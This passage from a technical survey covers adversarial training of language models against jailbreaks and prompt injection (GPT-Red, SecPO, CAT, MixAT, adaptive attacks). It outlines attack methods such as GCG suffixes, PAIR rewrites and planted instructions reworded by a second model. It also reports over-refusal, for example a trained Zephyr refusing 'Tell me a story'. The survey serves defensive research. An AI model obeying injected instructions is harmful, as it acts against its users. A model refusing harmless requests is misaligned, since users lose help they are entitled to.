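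OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself, and lost no general ability. Most of these tests used GPT-Red's own attacks, and KataGo's history suggests that an attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6 would do better. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for a 2025 competition, but GPT-Red is a stronger attacker than those people were. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for them.

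Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its Claude models for refusing to follow malicious instructions in simulated web content. An attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 1.4% once Anthropic added classifiers and other safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

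Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web-browsing agents against learned attackers in a simulated web. The untrained agent completed 74.89% of its tasks without an attack and 23.00% when a strong outside model placed one injection per task. Adversarial training added 7.72 points, but every version of the agent still lost at least 47.66 points to the attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust models it tested remain vulnerable to its strongest attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

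### Why text changes the problem

An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, for example by 1/255, but can't change a token slightly because tokens are discrete. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing one word of "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" can turn it into a request for help with murder, while rewriting a request completely can leave its meaning intact. Attackers often don't need to keep their changes small either, because the owner of a web page can write anything on it. Threat models for language models therefore usually specify where the attacker may write, and sometimes how much.

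The search for a harmful text is also slow. A standard attack, GCG, appends a string of tokens to a request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, then has to run the model to see which ones help. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimising one string usually takes 500 steps of 512 model runs, or 256,000 runs. By comparison, PGD training on CIFAR-10 typically needs ten gradient computations to attack a picture.

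### Training on discrete prompts

One approach is to train on real text despite the computation it takes. R2D2, by Mazeika and co-workers, trains on GCG strings and saves time by improving each string for only a few steps at a time. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), reports that each weight update still took about 26 minutes on one processor.

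Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, search for whole sentences instead, with other language models doing the writing and scoring. Their method defends against prompt injection and works as follows:

1. Take a task with some data to process, and plant an instruction from another task in the data.
2. Ask a second language model for eight rewordings of the planted instruction. Run the model in training on all of them, and ask a third model to score how far each answer obeys the instruction.
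3. Keep the most effective wording and repeat, for 30 rounds and 240 attempts in all.
4. Train the model to prefer the answer to the original task over the answer to the planted one.

The last step uses the loss

−log σ( β · log[π(y|x′) / π₀(y|x)] − β · log[π(ŷ|x′) / π₀(ŷ|x)] )

Here x is the clean input and x′ the injected one, y is the wanted answer and ŷ the unwanted one. The model in training is π, and the original model is π₀. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed weight. The standard version of this loss has x′ in all four places, which ties the model to the original's behaviour on injected inputs, the behaviour the training should change. With the same training attacks, the new loss cut attack success rates by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

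Training a model with 8 billion weights took 18 hours on 16 processors. Chen and colleagues then reused the stored attacks, without searching for new ones, to train Qwen3.6, which has 27 billion weights. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the original model, 78.8% against a model with an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, and 8.8% (7 of 80 cases) against the newly trained model. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, from 88.9% before training to 89.1% after.

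### Training on continuous perturbations

The cheaper answer is to attack the numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The result usually matches no real text. Xhonneux and colleagues call their method CAT. It takes a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, and spends ten gradient steps looking for the change δ to the embeddings that makes ŷ most likely. In Mistral-7B, δ could move each embedding by up to 5% of the average embedding's length. Training then adjusts the weights to

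minimise over θ the expected value of [ −log p(y|x + δ) + log p(ŷ|x + δ) − log p(yᵤ|xᵤ) ]

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it to give good answers yᵤ to ordinary requests xᵤ, with no attack. Without it, a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. In practice the first two terms have half the weight of the third, and the training data contain seven ordinary examples for each harmful one.

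The second term needs a limit because it has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term from −4.6 to −9.2, although the model was already unlikely to give that answer. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore make the term almost flat below a cut-off, usually −5. When training pushed the term much lower, models tended to stop answering harmless requests.

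A full training run took about 234,000 passes through the network with CAT, compared with 166 million with R2D2. CAPO, a related method, replaces the ordinary examples with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations of deeper layers. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) explains that these layers represent concepts more abstractly, so robustness there may last better than robustness to changed inputs. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and three later layers, with an ℓ2 limit of 6 and 16 PGD steps. Most versions use perturbations that push the model towards a chosen harmful answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes this target to cover a wider range of behaviour.

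### Does the robustness carry over to real prompts?

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after CAT. AutoDAN and PAIR both produce readable prompts. PAIR does this by having another language model repeatedly rewrite the request.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
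| Zephyr-7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Robustness to embedding changes carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN attacks, but unreliably to PAIR. GCG adds text to the original request, while PAIR can rewrite the request so thoroughly that most of its tokens change, which probably puts it much further from anything the model was trained on. Each test used only 40 harmful requests, so a single request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points.

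The attacks used in training seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3 with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under continuous attacks and under GCG, but judging by its p-value, it is based on only about four models.

In a preliminary test on Gemma, adversarial training with a single attack step worked about as well as training with ten, lowering GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points. Single-step training can collapse, so this result needs checking with a multi-step attack on the embeddings.

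### Mixing the two

*MixAT* (2025) combines real text with continuous changes. Its perturbation set is

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

The method runs the embedding attack on the original harmful request in half the training batches, and in the other half it first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. In the next table, the attacker succeeds on a request if any of the tested attacks works on it, so the success rate is the counterpart of union accuracy. The last three columns give the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

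| Model | Attack success, original | CAT | MixAT | Harmless answered, original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

CAT looks much weaker in these tests than in its own paper, mainly because of attacks that rewrite the request. One such attack, PAIR, succeeded on 70% of requests against the CAT version of Llama-3, slightly more than the 67.5% against the original model. It succeeded on 42.5% against the released CAT version of Zephyr, so the 10% in the earlier table may have been too favourable to CAT.

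Training on paraphrases alone left Zephyr's combined attack success rate at 77.5%. Training on both kinds of attack in separate batches lowered it to 22.5%, and applying one on top of the other lowered it to 15%. MixAT's main remaining weakness was GCG. Adding some GCG strings to the training data halved the rate to 7.5%, but made training take nearly eight times as long.

### The cost in refused requests

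On three of the four models in the table, MixAT more than halved the share of harmless requests the model answered. CAT reduced it by about as much. When robustness is measured by refusals, part of it therefore comes from the model refusing too much.

Xhonneux and colleagues found an extreme case in the R2D2 version of Zephyr, which answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered harmful requests when they were worded politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. Common benchmarks can miss the problem because they test the model without chat formatting, and the refusals appear mainly when that formatting is used.

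Part of the loss of usefulness can be adjusted after training. MixAT trains a small set of added weights. On Zephyr, scaling these weights down to between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Scaling them above full strength quickly made the model refuse too much.

SecPO and OpenAI report no comparable loss from training against prompt injection. This is likely because the right response to an injection is to carry on with the user's task, so the training penalizes a model that refuses everything. In jailbreak training, the right response is a refusal, so a model can easily learn to refuse too often.

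### Stronger attacks after the defence

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Three of the twelve defences trained the model on examples of attacks, and the adapted attacks succeeded against those 96% to 100% of the time. In a competition to break some of the defences, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

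According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks fails for the same reason as in image classifiers, and only attacks optimised during training have produced meaningful robustness. *MixAT* supports this with a test in which preparing all the training attacks in advance on the original model roughly doubled the combined attack success rate, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3. The larger SecPO model is a partial exception, since it trained on stored attacks and still resisted the search attack of Nasr and colleagues. But those stored attacks came from a long search against another model while that model was being trained, so their strength may matter more than whether they are new. CAT and MixAT were not among the twelve defences, and their success rates come mostly from standard attacks, so an adapted attack might well raise them.

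### Do larger models gain more?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Larger models were not always more robust. On the spam task, GCG succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

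With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, and were often more robust to a kind of attack they had not trained on. But each example takes more computation to process in a larger model, and smaller models gained more robustness from the same amount of computation. A larger model is therefore the better choice when good adversarial examples are scarce, and a smaller one when computing time is limited.

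Howe and colleagues also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack success rate rose at every model size. As an illustration, if the computation an attacker needs grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used four times as much computation for training would only double the amount the attacker needs. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders of large enough models might eventually have the advantage. However, that extrapolates beyond the model sizes tested and from attacks that only append tokens to a text.
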